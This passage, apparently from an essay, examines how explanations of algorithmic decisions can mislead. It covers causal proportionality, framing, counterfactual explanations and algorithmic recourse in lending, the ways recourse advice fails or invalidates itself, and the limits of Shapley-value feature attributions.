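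Real comparisons are seldom as simple as the ones in the table, and Lipton leaves open what to say when two cases differ in several ways. Suppose the colleague had 12 points for age, 7 for debt and 1 for income, for a total of 20. Age and debt favoured the colleague, while income favoured the applicant. One could argue for citing age, because that difference alone would have changed the applicant's result and the difference in debt would not. But if the applicant had needed both differences to reach 18, this reasoning would not favour either of them.

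### How precisely to describe a cause

After choosing which cause to cite, a speaker must still decide how much detail to give. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) separates this decision from the choice between different causes. A wet road and an angry driver are different causes of a car crash, and either could have been present without the other. "The car was doing 50 miles an hour" and "the car was doing more than 30" describe the same cause at two levels of detail.

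The standard example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees a scarlet target and pecks. "It pecked because the target was scarlet" seems true, but it suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson target. "It pecked because the target was red" seems better, although it is less precise.

James Woodward turned this preference into a requirement that he calls proportionality. As Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, presents it, a proportional explanation meets two conditions:

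- it conveys accurate information about when the effect would have been different;
- it conveys only such information, so that every alternative to the stated cause goes with a change in the effect.

"Because it was red" meets both conditions. "Because it was scarlet" fails the first if it means "scarlet rather than any other colour", since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Listing the pigeon's response to every shade separately would avoid that error but fail the second condition, because the list would distinguish scarlet from crimson when the pigeon treats them alike.

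Whether the scarlet explanation is true depends on how strictly one defines a cause. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, compares two definitions. Under the weaker one, the target's being scarlet caused the pecking if some change of colour would have stopped it, and a change to blue would have. Under the stronger one, every change from scarlet would have to stop the pecking, so the explanation is false because a change to crimson would not have. Woodward mostly uses the weaker definition but doesn't think either is more correct. Under either definition, a hearer will form the same false belief about crimson.

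Harding and colleagues get this result from their model of speaker and hearer. Bob has seen the pigeon peck at a scarlet target and wants to buy targets for a demonstration, but he doesn't know whether crimson or blue would work too. If Alice explains the peck by saying "because it's scarlet", he infers that only scarlet works, since a helpful speaker who knew about crimson would have said "red". Harding and colleagues give no figures for this case. Bob's probability that crimson works falls from 50% to about 7% if the speaker's rationality is 10, as in the thatched-roof example, and the literal hearer is perfectly rational and breaks ties at random.

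Bob loses little by buying too few colours, but excess detail can do more harm. In an example from *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, a 32-pound picture falls off the wall, and it would have fallen at any weight above 20 pounds. Someone who hears that it fell because it weighed 32 pounds may hang a 25-pound mirror the same way. Similarly, a lender might tell an applicant that they were rejected because of their car loan, when its model treats all debts alike. The applicant could then move the balance to a credit card, apply again and be rejected again.

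Franklin-Hall doubts that proportionality can pick out the right level of detail. Suppose the scarlet explanation means "scarlet rather than cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so this explanation meets both conditions just as well as "red rather than not red". A defender could exclude it by requiring an explanation to cover every possible cause of the pecking. But pigeons may also peck when someone feeds them, tickles their chins or stimulates their brains with electricity. The best explanation would then be that the pigeon saw something red, or got some food, or felt a tickle, and so on. Franklin-Hall says that explanations this abstract bring on "a kind of explanatory hypoxia".

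Blanchard replies that there is a good reason to prefer red to scarlet, but that it doesn't carry over to the long list. Any change from scarlet to cyan is a change from red to something else, so the red explanation contains everything in the scarlet-cyan one and adds information about other colours. The long list, however, leaves out something the red explanation contains, which is the one thing somebody could have changed to stop the pecking. For all a hearer could tell from the list, the pigeon pecked because of the food, in which case changing the colour would have made no difference.

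This seems right for people who want explanations in order to act on them, such as tenants and loan applicants. But the red explanation isn't better in every respect, since it lacks the list's true information about food and tickling. Woodward has also conceded to Franklin-Hall that earlier formulations of proportionality, including his own, were inadequate. His revised version drops the second condition and favours explanations that more fully capture when the effect would vary. By that standard, a shade-by-shade account of the pigeon is longer than the red explanation but no worse.

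Like a long list of possible reasons, a lender's statement that "You did not meet our criteria" covers every ground for refusal without identifying the one that applied. Under American lending rules, a lender can't explain a refusal just by citing its internal standards or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

Adding detail about a cause does not always fix a vague explanation. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* borrows a case from the philosopher Larry Wright in which a house burns down after a candle falls on a curtain. A detailed account of the candle's fall would rule out an electrical fault and many other possible causes. But suppose the candle had fallen before, so the family had treated the curtain with fire retardant. They want to know why the curtain burned this time, when they had expected it not to. More detail about the candle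 would not answer that question. They need to know that a recent cleaning wore the retardant off.

A person can know a complete theory and still lack an explanation. Woodward recalls that in the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said he did not understand superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance. Feynman had helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave, and the answer presumably followed from it in principle. But Woodward thinks an explanation has to show which factors make the difference, and nobody had yet worked those out.

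### Equivalent descriptions

Two phrases can refer to the same cause, but one may help a hearer more than the other. Suppose a short circuit started a fire and was also the most noteworthy event of the year. "The most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire" is true, but most people would learn more from "The short circuit caused the fire." Harding and colleagues attribute this to the effort of working out what the longer phrase refers to. They add that the longer phrase would be better for someone who had heard all about the event but didn't know the term "short circuit".

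Wording can affect people's judgement even when they understand both versions. The same cup can be described as half full or half empty, and the same minced beef as 75% lean or 25% fat. Psychologists call such pairs equivalent frames, and have often found that people judge the same thing more favourably under the positive description. Many of them took this for a plain error of reasoning, because the two descriptions are true in the same circumstances.

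The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that responding differently to equivalent descriptions often isn't an error, because a speaker's choice of description carries information. In one of their experiments, people poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one. When the researchers then asked for the half-empty cup, people tended to choose the one that had started out full. A speaker who calls a cup half empty therefore gives the listener some evidence that it used to be fuller.

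"Half empty" is true whenever "half full" is, but choosing one phrase is a different event from choosing the other, and a hearer can reasonably respond to the difference. This is the same use of Bayes' rule as in the case of Suzy's tests.

The same inference can make a true explanation misleading. Suppose a lender tells an applicant, "We refused you because you paid late in 2 of the last 24 months." The lender could have said that the applicant paid on time in only 22 of those months. Mentioning the late payments suggests that they are unusual, as they would be if most customers always paid on time. If the lender's typical customer pays late in 4 months out of 24, the applicant will wrongly conclude that they pay late more often than most customers.

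Sher and McKenzie's argument doesn't justify every response to a frame. People make a mistake if they see both descriptions side by side and still prefer the beef labelled "75% lean" to the same beef labelled "25% fat". They also make a mistake if they prefer it when they know the speaker chose the description by tossing a coin. A butcher will call the beef 75% lean whether or not that is lean for minced beef, so customers should infer very little from the butcher's wording.

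### The 1995 pill warning

In October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer contraceptive pills containing desogestrel or gestodene roughly doubled the risk of blood clots in the veins compared with older pills. In absolute terms, about 1 in 7,000 women on the older pills had a clot each year, and about 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. Pregnancy carried a higher risk of clots than either type of pill, with about 4 cases in every 7,000 pregnancies by the figures then in use.

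"Doubled" and "rose from 1 to 2 in 7,000" are not equivalent frames. The second implies the first, but a risk that rose from 1 to 2 in 7 also doubled. A woman who heard only that the risk had doubled had to guess the original risk. She could also reason, much as Sher and McKenzie's hearers do, that a government committee would not send doctors an urgent warning about a small danger. The committee said that nobody needed to stop taking the pill before getting medical advice, but many women stopped anyway.

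The number of abortions among women living in England and Wales had fallen every year since 1990, to about 154,000 in 1995, but rose 9% to about 168,000 in 1996. In *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007) attribute about 13,000 extra abortions to the warning. The sudden reversal makes it likely that the warning caused a good part of the increase. The 13,000 estimate is much less certain, because it is close to the total difference between the two years and there was no comparable group of women who had not heard the news. Abortions also kept rising in 1997 and 1998, which suggests that other causes contributed.

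The warning was a statement of risk and not a full explanation. The committee did not say why any particular woman had had a clot, or how the newer pills might produce one. Getting from the risk to an explanation takes a further step, and in 2002 a court in London had to decide whether it could take it. Women who had used the newer pills were suing the manufacturers and had to show that the pills had probably caused their clots. If the newer pills multiply the risk by r, then on the simplest assumptions the share of users' clots that would not have happened on the older pills is

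(r − 1) / r

This is more than half only if r is greater than 2. The judge found that r was most likely about 1.7, which makes the share 41%, and the women lost.

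## When a true counterfactual is bad advice

An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved the loan if they had less debt will probably try to pay some off. But the bank's statement is about a past decision, based on the figures the applicant supplied then. Whether paying off debt will lead to approval next time depends on how the applicant pays it off, and sometimes on what other applicants do.

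### How software finds a counterfactual

The usual method goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Let x be the applicant's inputs and h(x) the decision that the lender's model gives for them. The software searches for the nearest set of inputs x′ that gets the other decision:

choose x′ to minimize dist(x, x′), subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)

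The programmer decides how to measure distance and may require x′ to look like a real applicant. Some programs start from x and change the inputs step by step in the direction that moves the model's score fastest. Others try inputs in a small sphere around x and enlarge the sphere until the decision flips. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a later version that replaces distance with a measure of how hard the changes are to make and rules out changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

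Whatever the search method, the software puts new numbers into the model and checks the decision. The model contains no information about how one input affects another in the applicant's life, and because every extra change adds to the distance, the search changes an input only when that helps. The search therefore treats the inputs as "independently manipulable", as *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) puts it. That is a sensible way to study a model, since holding savings fixed shows what the debt alone contributed to the decision, but applicants can't always hold their savings fixed.

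### Paying debt out of savings

Suppose, to invent a simple case, that a lender approves an application when

2 × savings − debt ≥ 20

with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant has savings of 20 and debt of 30, and so scores 10. The lender says, "Had your debt been 20, we would have approved you." This is true, since 40 − 20 = 20. What happens next depends on where the applicant finds the money.

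| What the applicant does | Savings | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Pays off 10 with a gift from a relative | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pays off 10 from savings | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Puts a gift of 5 into savings | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| Borrows 10 more and keeps it as savings | 30 | 40 | 20 |

Paying from savings brings the debt down to exactly the level the lender named, but the score falls from 10 to 0. If the applicant repays r this way, the score is 2(20 − r) − (30 − r) = 10 − r, so every dollar repaid lowers the score. The lender's statement is still true of the original application, but it is misleading because an applicant who had never heard it might well have left the savings alone and kept a score of 10.

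Raising savings to 25 would also have flipped the decision, and it is a smaller change than cutting debt to 20 if distance is the sum of the changes. The software would report the debt only if it counted a dollar of debt as less than half the effort of a dollar of savings. But naming savings instead would not remove the problem, because an applicant who borrowed 5 to bring savings up to 25 would score 50 − 35 = 15, which is still too low.

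The lender could prevent the mistake by adding "and your savings the same". That is easy when the model has two inputs, but a real model may have dozens, and the applicant would have to work out which of them a given step would change.

### Searching for actions instead

For Karimi and colleagues, a counterfactual gives people a destination without a route. They prove that someone who changes only the inputs it names will, in general, arrive at the inputs it describes if and only if the changed inputs have no effect on any others. Their remedy is to search over actions. An action A is an intervention in a structural causal model of the applicant's circumstances, and x_A is the set of inputs that the applicant would have afterwards:

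choose A to minimize cost(A), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

The software finds x_A in three steps. First, it uses the applicant's actual inputs to work out the background values that set this applicant apart from others. Then it replaces the equations for the variables that the action sets directly. Finally, it recalculates everything that depends on those variables.

Their example is an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender approves when salary + 5 × balance is at least $225,000, and this applicant scores $200,000. The counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in this position save 30% of their salary, so that

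balance = 0.3 × salary + u

where u covers everything else that affects the balance. For this applicant, u is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. A raise of $10,000 would lift the balance to 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly $225,000. The counterfactual asked for a raise of $25,000 because it ignored the extra saving.

By the researchers' measure, the $10,000 raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance, though many people would find the $5,000 easier to get. The equations also leave out time. Someone who reapplied within a week of the raise would still have $25,000 in the bank and score only $210,000.

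Ignoring side effects can also make advice fail. In another of their examples, a team wants a better rice harvest, and the counterfactual advice is to use a higher field. But moving 100 metres uphill lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the yield may not improve.

Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit data. It recommended that a 32-year-old man wait a year and ask for $800 less, whereas the standard method recommended waiting six years. For 50 applicants the models had turned down, the standard recommendations took on average 39% more effort to follow than theirs with one type of model and 65% more with another.

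The savings and debt case doesn't quite fit their framework, because one payment changes two inputs at once. They mention such actions but leave them for later work. A modeller can handle this one by adding a repayment variable r, with savings equal to 20 − r and debt equal to 30 − r. The search would then find that no repayment from savings leads to approval.

To give this advice, the software needs the true graph of which variables affect which, as well as the equations. The proofs also assume that no hidden factor influences several variables, and that the background values can be recovered from the inputs. Karimi and colleagues accept that the true model is rarely known, but reply, fairly, that the standard method makes causal assumptions too, either that the inputs don't affect one another or that people can hold them fixed without effort. Still, a wrong equation can also produce bad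 advice. For example, an applicant who spends the whole raise will not have the extra $3,000 that the equation predicts from what people usually save.

### Approval without improvement

The last row of the savings table is a success by Karimi and colleagues' standard. If the lender counts borrowed money as savings, an applicant who borrows another 10 and leaves it in the bank gets the loan. But savings minus debt stays at −10, so the applicant is probably no more likely to repay. A search over actions could recommend this unless someone rules it out.

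König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, separate acceptance by a model from improvement in whatever the model is trying to predict. Someone with Covid who takes cough drops may persuade a symptom checker that they are healthy, but they are just as infected as before. Let L be 1 if the applicant really is creditworthy, and L̂ be 1 if the model predicts so. Causal recourse looks for the cheapest action after which

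P(L̂ = 1) ≥ t

for some chosen probability t. Improvement-focused recourse requires instead that

P(L = 1) ≥ t

In three test settings where people could game the model with little effort, improvement rates were close to zero for counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, while the improvement-focused method reliably led to improvement. Where gaming was impossible, causal recourse also led to improvement. The improvement-focused actions took more effort.

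That extra effort is hard to justify for an applicant who was already creditworthy. Suppose a good programmer fails to get an interview because a model screens applicants by their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and all of this programmer's code is private. Publishing some of it would not improve their skills, but it would correct the model's mistake. Advising them to take a master's degree instead, because it would improve their skills, could waste two years of their time.

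### Better borrowers and more errors

Even advice that makes people better borrowers can make a lender's decisions less accurate. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) prove this in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* for a lender with the most accurate possible model. The nearest counterfactual lies on the boundary between refusal and approval, where people are as likely to default as to repay.

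If a lender refuses 100 applicants who each have a 10% chance of repaying, it makes 10 errors on average. Now suppose that all 100 follow the advice they receive, reach the boundary and get their loans. If the changes make them better borrowers, each has a 50% chance of repaying, so the lender makes 50 errors. If the changes affect only the figures on the form, 90 default. In the paper's example, with two overlapping groups of equal size, the error rate rises from about 12% (which the paper rounds to 0.1) to 31% when people truly improve, and to 50% when they don't.

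Fokkema and colleagues count any rise in the error rate as harm, which is debatable. Suppose the lender gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses from a default. On average, it then earns nothing whether it refuses all 100 applicants or lends to all of them and 50 repay. But if it lends, 50 people get loans they can repay, whereas only 10 could have repaid one before following the lender's advice. The other 50 are harmed, because they default on loans they got by following that advice. If the advice makes nobody more able to repay, the lender loses too, because 90 people default and only 10 repay.

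A lender that expects people to follow its advice may raise its threshold in advance. In the savings example, it could move the threshold from 20 to 30, knowing that anyone who scores at least 20 will make up the difference. An applicant with 20 points, who would previously have got the loan without extra work, now has to do some. If that work changes only the applicants' figures, the same people get loans as before, but only after this extra work. If it makes them better borrowers, the error rate falls, and this is the only case in which the theory shows a benefit.

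The researchers also ran experiments on census and credit data, in which the error rate usually rose but sometimes fell. With the standard counterfactual method on the census data, it fell from 15% to 5% for one model and rose from 18% to 76% for another. No real applicants followed the advice, so a separate model estimated how people with the new inputs would have turned out. Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is unsuitable for broad use unless it is beneficial nearly all the time, a standard that little advice of any kind would meet.

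### Advice that stops working when people follow it

Companies retrain their models, and the new data may include people who followed advice based on the old model. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model favors applicants with a master's degree or a busy GitHub account, so the company can truthfully tell an applicant that more GitHub activity would have led to an interview. But some tools generate daily activity automatically. If many applicants use them, activity stops indicating skill, the retrained model gives it no weight, and the applicants who followed the advice are rejected again. The company's statement is still true of the original model, but applicants who relied on it to predict the next decision were wrong.

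König and colleagues call a method of giving advice performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts everyone whose inputs the old model would have accepted. This must hold whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. They assume the new model is the best possible predictor for its data.

The theory depends on whether an input is a cause or an effect of what the company wants to know. A degree is a cause of being qualified, because studying teaches people to program. GitHub activity is an effect, because people who can program tend to post code. König and colleagues prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can invalidate itself in only two ways:

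- it tells people to change an effect, such as their GitHub activity;
- an effect influences who receives advice or what the advice is.

Using GitHub activity to decide who gets advice can cause trouble even when the advice is to take a degree, as the paper shows with an artificial example. Half of all applicants have a degree. Applicants' autonomy, which the company can't see, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, while those without one need more than 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among those without one, only the qualified are.

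The company accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. It therefore accepts everyone with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified, and refuses people who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity. The people it refuses all have autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they all take degrees, only those above 0.45 become qualified, which is 0.10/0.55, or 18% of them. Suppose they make up 20% of the new data, and the original mix of applicants makes up the other 80%. The share of people with degrees who are qualified is then

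(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.18) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.43

which is below 50%, so the new model refuses everyone with a degree, including people who had one from the start. Yet the advice was to acquire a real cause of competence, and some of the people who took it did become competent.

To rule this out completely, the company would have to stop using effects in its model, which could make the model much less accurate. König and colleagues also prove that never advising people to change an effect is enough under either of two weaker conditions. One is that the unseen influences are drawn afresh each time. Their example is a psychiatric patient who asks to spend a day outside, where that day's weather might affect the risk. The other is that the unseen influences stay the same and a person's old and new inputs are equally informative about them. This holds in many simple causal models, such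 as those where the unseen influences are added on.

In simulations and a test based on college grades, the researchers retrained each model with one third of the data coming from people who had followed advice. In the college test, acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80% if the advice came from standard counterfactuals or causal recourse. With improvement-focused advice, acceptance rates did not change in any setting. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the experiments show how badly advice can fail but don't measure how often it fails.

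Applicants can also reduce one another's chances without the model being retrained, for instance when a college has a fixed number of places. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) studies recourse under such limits, where one person's success can change others' options. Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, also finds that minimizing the burden on each individual neglects the hidden burdens recourse places on everyone else.

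A lender could protect people who follow its advice by promising to judge them by the old model for, say, a year. It would then bear the cost of any gaming that its advice encouraged, which would give it a reason to advise more carefully.

### A test with student internships

Researchers have proposed more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals but have seldom checked whether counterfactuals help people reverse a decision. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, asked people recruited online to act as career counsellors for college students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills. The counsellor read the hiring manager's feedback and chose up to four courses, each worth one star, from a three-semester timetable.

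The students were short of money and at risk of eviction, so the counsellors had to get them accepted as early as possible. The counsellors earned a bonus of 10 cents for a plan that worked within one semester, 5 cents for two and 1 cent for three, and nothing if the application failed again. In practice, no plan could work in fewer than two semesters.

The feedback was always accurate. Some counsellors received a counterfactual with their tasks, which gave star ratings that would have got the student accepted. Others received reason codes, which listed the three most important skills in order. Neither accounted for the timetable. In "aligned" tasks, the student could complete the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. In "misaligned" tasks, those courses took three semesters, although a different combination would have worked in two.

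Two more experiments compared reason codes with feature attributions, displayed as bars showing each skill's importance, and with a pair of counterfactuals. In each cell below, the second figure is for reason codes.

| Compared with reason codes | Participants | Accepted | Semesters, aligned | Semesters, misaligned | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 100 | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% / 26% |
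| Feature attributions | 100 | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% / 24% |
| Two counterfactuals | 102 | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% / 25% |

A single counterfactual did not significantly raise the acceptance rate. It saved a little time when it fitted the timetable and added almost half a semester when it didn't. Two counterfactuals led to more acceptances and saved time when one of them fitted into two semesters (2.13 semesters against 2.34). When neither fitted, participants took more than half a semester longer than with reason codes. They still preferred the counterfactuals, mostly because these were specific.

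Most people who received a counterfactual followed it closely. Some of those who received two felt they had to follow one of them, even though a faster plan existed. If the hiring manager had known the timetable and the student's situation, participants could reasonably have inferred that there was no better plan, much as Bob could have trusted Alice about the thatched roof if she had known what he was deciding.

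The semester averages cover only successful applications. This matters most for the pair of counterfactuals, with which more students were accepted, but later. A student might reasonably prefer the better odds. The task also suited reason codes because the underlying model was a simple weighted sum with the same weights for every student, so a ranking of skills was useful whatever the student's record. Finally, the participants were acting on behalf of invented students, with only pennies at stake.

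Upadhyay and colleagues are right that the misaligned result proves counterfactuals can fail in this way. They also note that real life contains many more circumstances that the software doesn't know about. But real applicants know their own circumstances much better than these participants knew the students', so it is hard to say whether they would follow a counterfactual as closely.

### Explanation or recommendation

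*From Explanation to Recommendation* (Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, 2022) proposes that recourse is a problem of recommendation, not explanation. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh connect this to the case of the 65-year-old, where the debt explanation leaves out age, the main factor.

The savings case supports the proposal up to a point. "Had your debt been 20, we would have approved you" is true of the lender's model, but "Reduce your debt to 20" is poor advice for someone who can only do it out of savings. The explanation and the advice have to meet different standards, so the truth of the explanation doesn't show that the advice is good. Good advice doesn't have to explain anything either. "Try the credit union across the road" may be the most useful thing a bank could say, but it gives no reason for the refusal.

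The proposal goes too far, though, if it means that the statement about debt isn't an explanation at all. Debt was one of the causes of the refusal, so the statement is still an explanation, but a poor one because it leaves out the main factor. If debt had been the main factor, the same sentence could have been both a good explanation and feasible advice. So we can't tell from the wording alone whether a lender is giving an explanation or advice, and it may well be giving both.

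The proposal is right that a lender who gives advice takes on extra duties. The lender should find out where the money would come from, consider whether the change would make the applicant a better risk, and say how long the offer stands. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien suggest borrowing a standard of feasibility from the capability approach, a theory in ethics about what people are actually able to do and be. Software may class a move to full-time work as feasible because people's working hours can change, but a parent with no childcare may be unable to make it.

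The lender would still have these duties if it called the statement "only an explanation", because it can foresee that applicants will act on what it tells them. The problem doesn't arise for people who don't need to act. Fokkema (2023), in *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification*, allows that counterfactuals can still give useful insight into a model in such cases, and Karimi and colleagues recommend them for audits. An auditor who changes the debt from 30 to 20 and leaves the savings at 20 learns how the model treats debt without having to pay any off.

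## Correct feature scores that do not answer what-if questions

A counterfactual describes one change to the inputs, while a feature attribution scores all of them. The best-known way to calculate these scores comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, a popular software tool, uses his method to divide a model's output among its inputs.

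Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in the set S keep the applicant's actual values and the others vary as they do across all applicants. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

score(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The square bracket is the change in the expected output when someone who already knows the inputs in S also learns input i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of learning in which exactly those inputs come before i. A score is therefore the average amount by which learning one input moves the expected output. All the scores together add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output, so they are a correct answer to the question of how to share out that difference.

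When a model only adds up points, its Shapley values also answer what-if questions. The 65-year-old borrower had 2, 5 and 4 points for age, debt and income, against averages of 5, 9 and 7 for all applicants. The Shapley values of the points total are −3, −4 and −3, the same shortfalls that the regulator's second method for finding principal reasons produced. With average points for debt, the borrower's total would have been 4 higher, whatever the other two inputs were.

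### Two models with the same scores

The problem arises when the effect of one input depends on another. For example, suppose two models use the same independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Model A outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Model B outputs 0.5 + 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂.

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the actual case | 1 | 1 |
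| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In model A, learning only that x₁ is 1 leaves the expected output at 0.5, because x₂ could be either value. Learning x₁ after x₂ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. The score of x₁ is the average of these two changes, 0 and 0.5, which is 0.25. In model B, learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.75, and learning it second raises it from 0.75 to 1, so x₁ again scores 0.25. In both models x₂ also scores 0.25.

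The two models therefore have identical explanations, with the same output, average and scores. But if both inputs flip, model A still outputs 1 and model B outputs 0. Nobody could tell from the explanation which would happen.

Many other models fit the same explanation. Suppose a model outputs t at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 − 2t at (0, 1). For every t from 0 to 0.5, its average is 0.5 and each input scores 0.25, so flipping both inputs could lead to any output between 0 and 1. The scores do contain some information about changes, though few people would do the algebra to find it. If outputs have to lie between 0 and 1, t can't be more than 0.5, so flipping either input alone must lower the output by at least half.

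### A limit on what scores can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that the scores can fail to show even whether a modest change in one input would raise or lower the output. Their result covers any attribution method with two common properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and some baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if, when a model's output is the sum of several parts, each input's score is the sum of its scores for those parts. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a neural network's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

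A model with a single input is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose income comes in five equally common levels, the applicant is at level 3, and two lenders use these invented models:

| Income level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Model D | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Because there is only one input, completeness fixes its score at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in both models. Increasing the input by one level raises the output to 0.8 in model C and lowers it to 0.4 in model D.

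Suppose someone reads a score of 0.2 and answers "more income would help" with probability p. They are right about model C with probability p and about model D with probability 1 − p. These probabilities sum to 1, just as they would for someone who ignored the score and tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that if a method is complete and linear, and the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule for reading its scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves near the applicant.

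"Rich enough" means, roughly, that the class includes models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant but differ elsewhere in a way that makes their scores match. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The scores depend on the average over everyone, so how a model treats people with very different incomes can offset how it treats people like this applicant. The theorem also applies to recourse and to the search for spurious features, which are irrelevant inputs that a model relies on.

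This result concerns what feature scores can guarantee. A particular lender's model might be much better behaved than model D, and a positive score for income might then usually mean that more income would help. But the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the model is well behaved.

The theorem leaves several ways to answer a what-if question. If people know that the model is linear, they can rely on its scores, as in the points example. A plain gradient, which is the slope of the output at the applicant's exact position, correctly predicts the effect of a tiny change but may be wrong about a $10,000 raise. The most direct way is to change the input and run the model again. One run at income level 4 would distinguish model C from model D. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, once the question is definite, repeated runs can outperform much more complicated attribution methods.

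A lender can do that in a moment, but an applicant who has only a letter with scores cannot. The lender could let applicants try other figures on its website, but a rival could then use the same page to copy the model, which is the problem FaithfulDefense was meant to solve.

### High scores for irrelevant inputs

A different complaint, made by Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, is that Shapley values can give credit to inputs that had nothing to do with the decision. Their test for relevance uses sets of inputs that guarantee a decision whatever the other inputs are. Such a set is minimal if no smaller part of it would also guarantee the decision. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva prefer this test because each minimal set can be read as a rule, and an irrelevant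 input appears in none of the rules.

One of their examples has three yes/no inputs, and it fits a lender that offers two kinds of loan. The lender approves a standard loan if the applicant has a clean payment record, and a guaranteed loan if the applicant has a guarantor. All eight combinations are equally common. An applicant who has missed payments but has a guarantor asks for a standard loan, and the lender refuses. "Standard loan" and "missed payments" together guarantee the refusal, and no other minimal set does, so the guarantor is irrelevant. But the Shapley values are

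- loan type: −1/4
- payment record: −3/8
- guarantor: +1/8

The scores add up to −1/2, which is the output, 0, minus the average, 1/2. Having a guarantor didn't help this applicant, because the lender ignores guarantors when it considers standard loans, but an applicant who reads this list could reasonably think it helped a little. The guarantor's 1/8 comes entirely from the orders in which we learn about the guarantor before the loan type, when the application might still be for a guaranteed loan.

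A relevant feature can also score zero. If the applicant had a clean record and a guarantor, the lender would approve the standard loan, and the loan type would score exactly zero. The loan type is still relevant, since "standard loan" and "clean record" are together enough for approval. Its score is zero because learning it raises the expected output by 1/4 if only the record is known and lowers it by 1/4 if only the guarantor is known, and the two effects cancel.

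To see how common such cases are, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no inputs. In 99.67% of them, an irrelevant input had a non-zero score for at least one combination of inputs. In 61.72%, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one at least once. A function counts toward the second figure if even one of its 16 combinations has this ranking error. Of all 1,048,576 individual decisions, only about 10% had it. Most of these functions are also nothing like a model that a lender would use. For small models that the researchers trained on six public datasets, the share of decisions with such an error ranged from 3.1% to 59.4%. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they later proved that functions with these problems exist for any number of inputs above two or three.

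All these figures concern exact Shapley values, which take too long to compute for most real models, so SHAP estimates them. In the tests on the six datasets, SHAP ranked the inputs in the same order as the exact values for only 3.53% of 3,200 decisions. The scores a user sees may therefore be wrong even as estimates of the exact values.

### Whether the scores or the readers are at fault

A defender of Shapley values can argue that the guarantor's score of 1/8 is true of the lender's model. If the applicant switched to a guaranteed loan, the lender would approve it, and only because of the guarantor. Huang and Marques-Silva write that an irrelevant input plays no role at all in changing the decision. That seems too strong here, because switching loans changes the decision only if the guarantor stays in place. The score gives a false impression of how the lender treated the standard application,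 but calling the guarantor "irrelevant" could lead an applicant to overlook a loan they would get.

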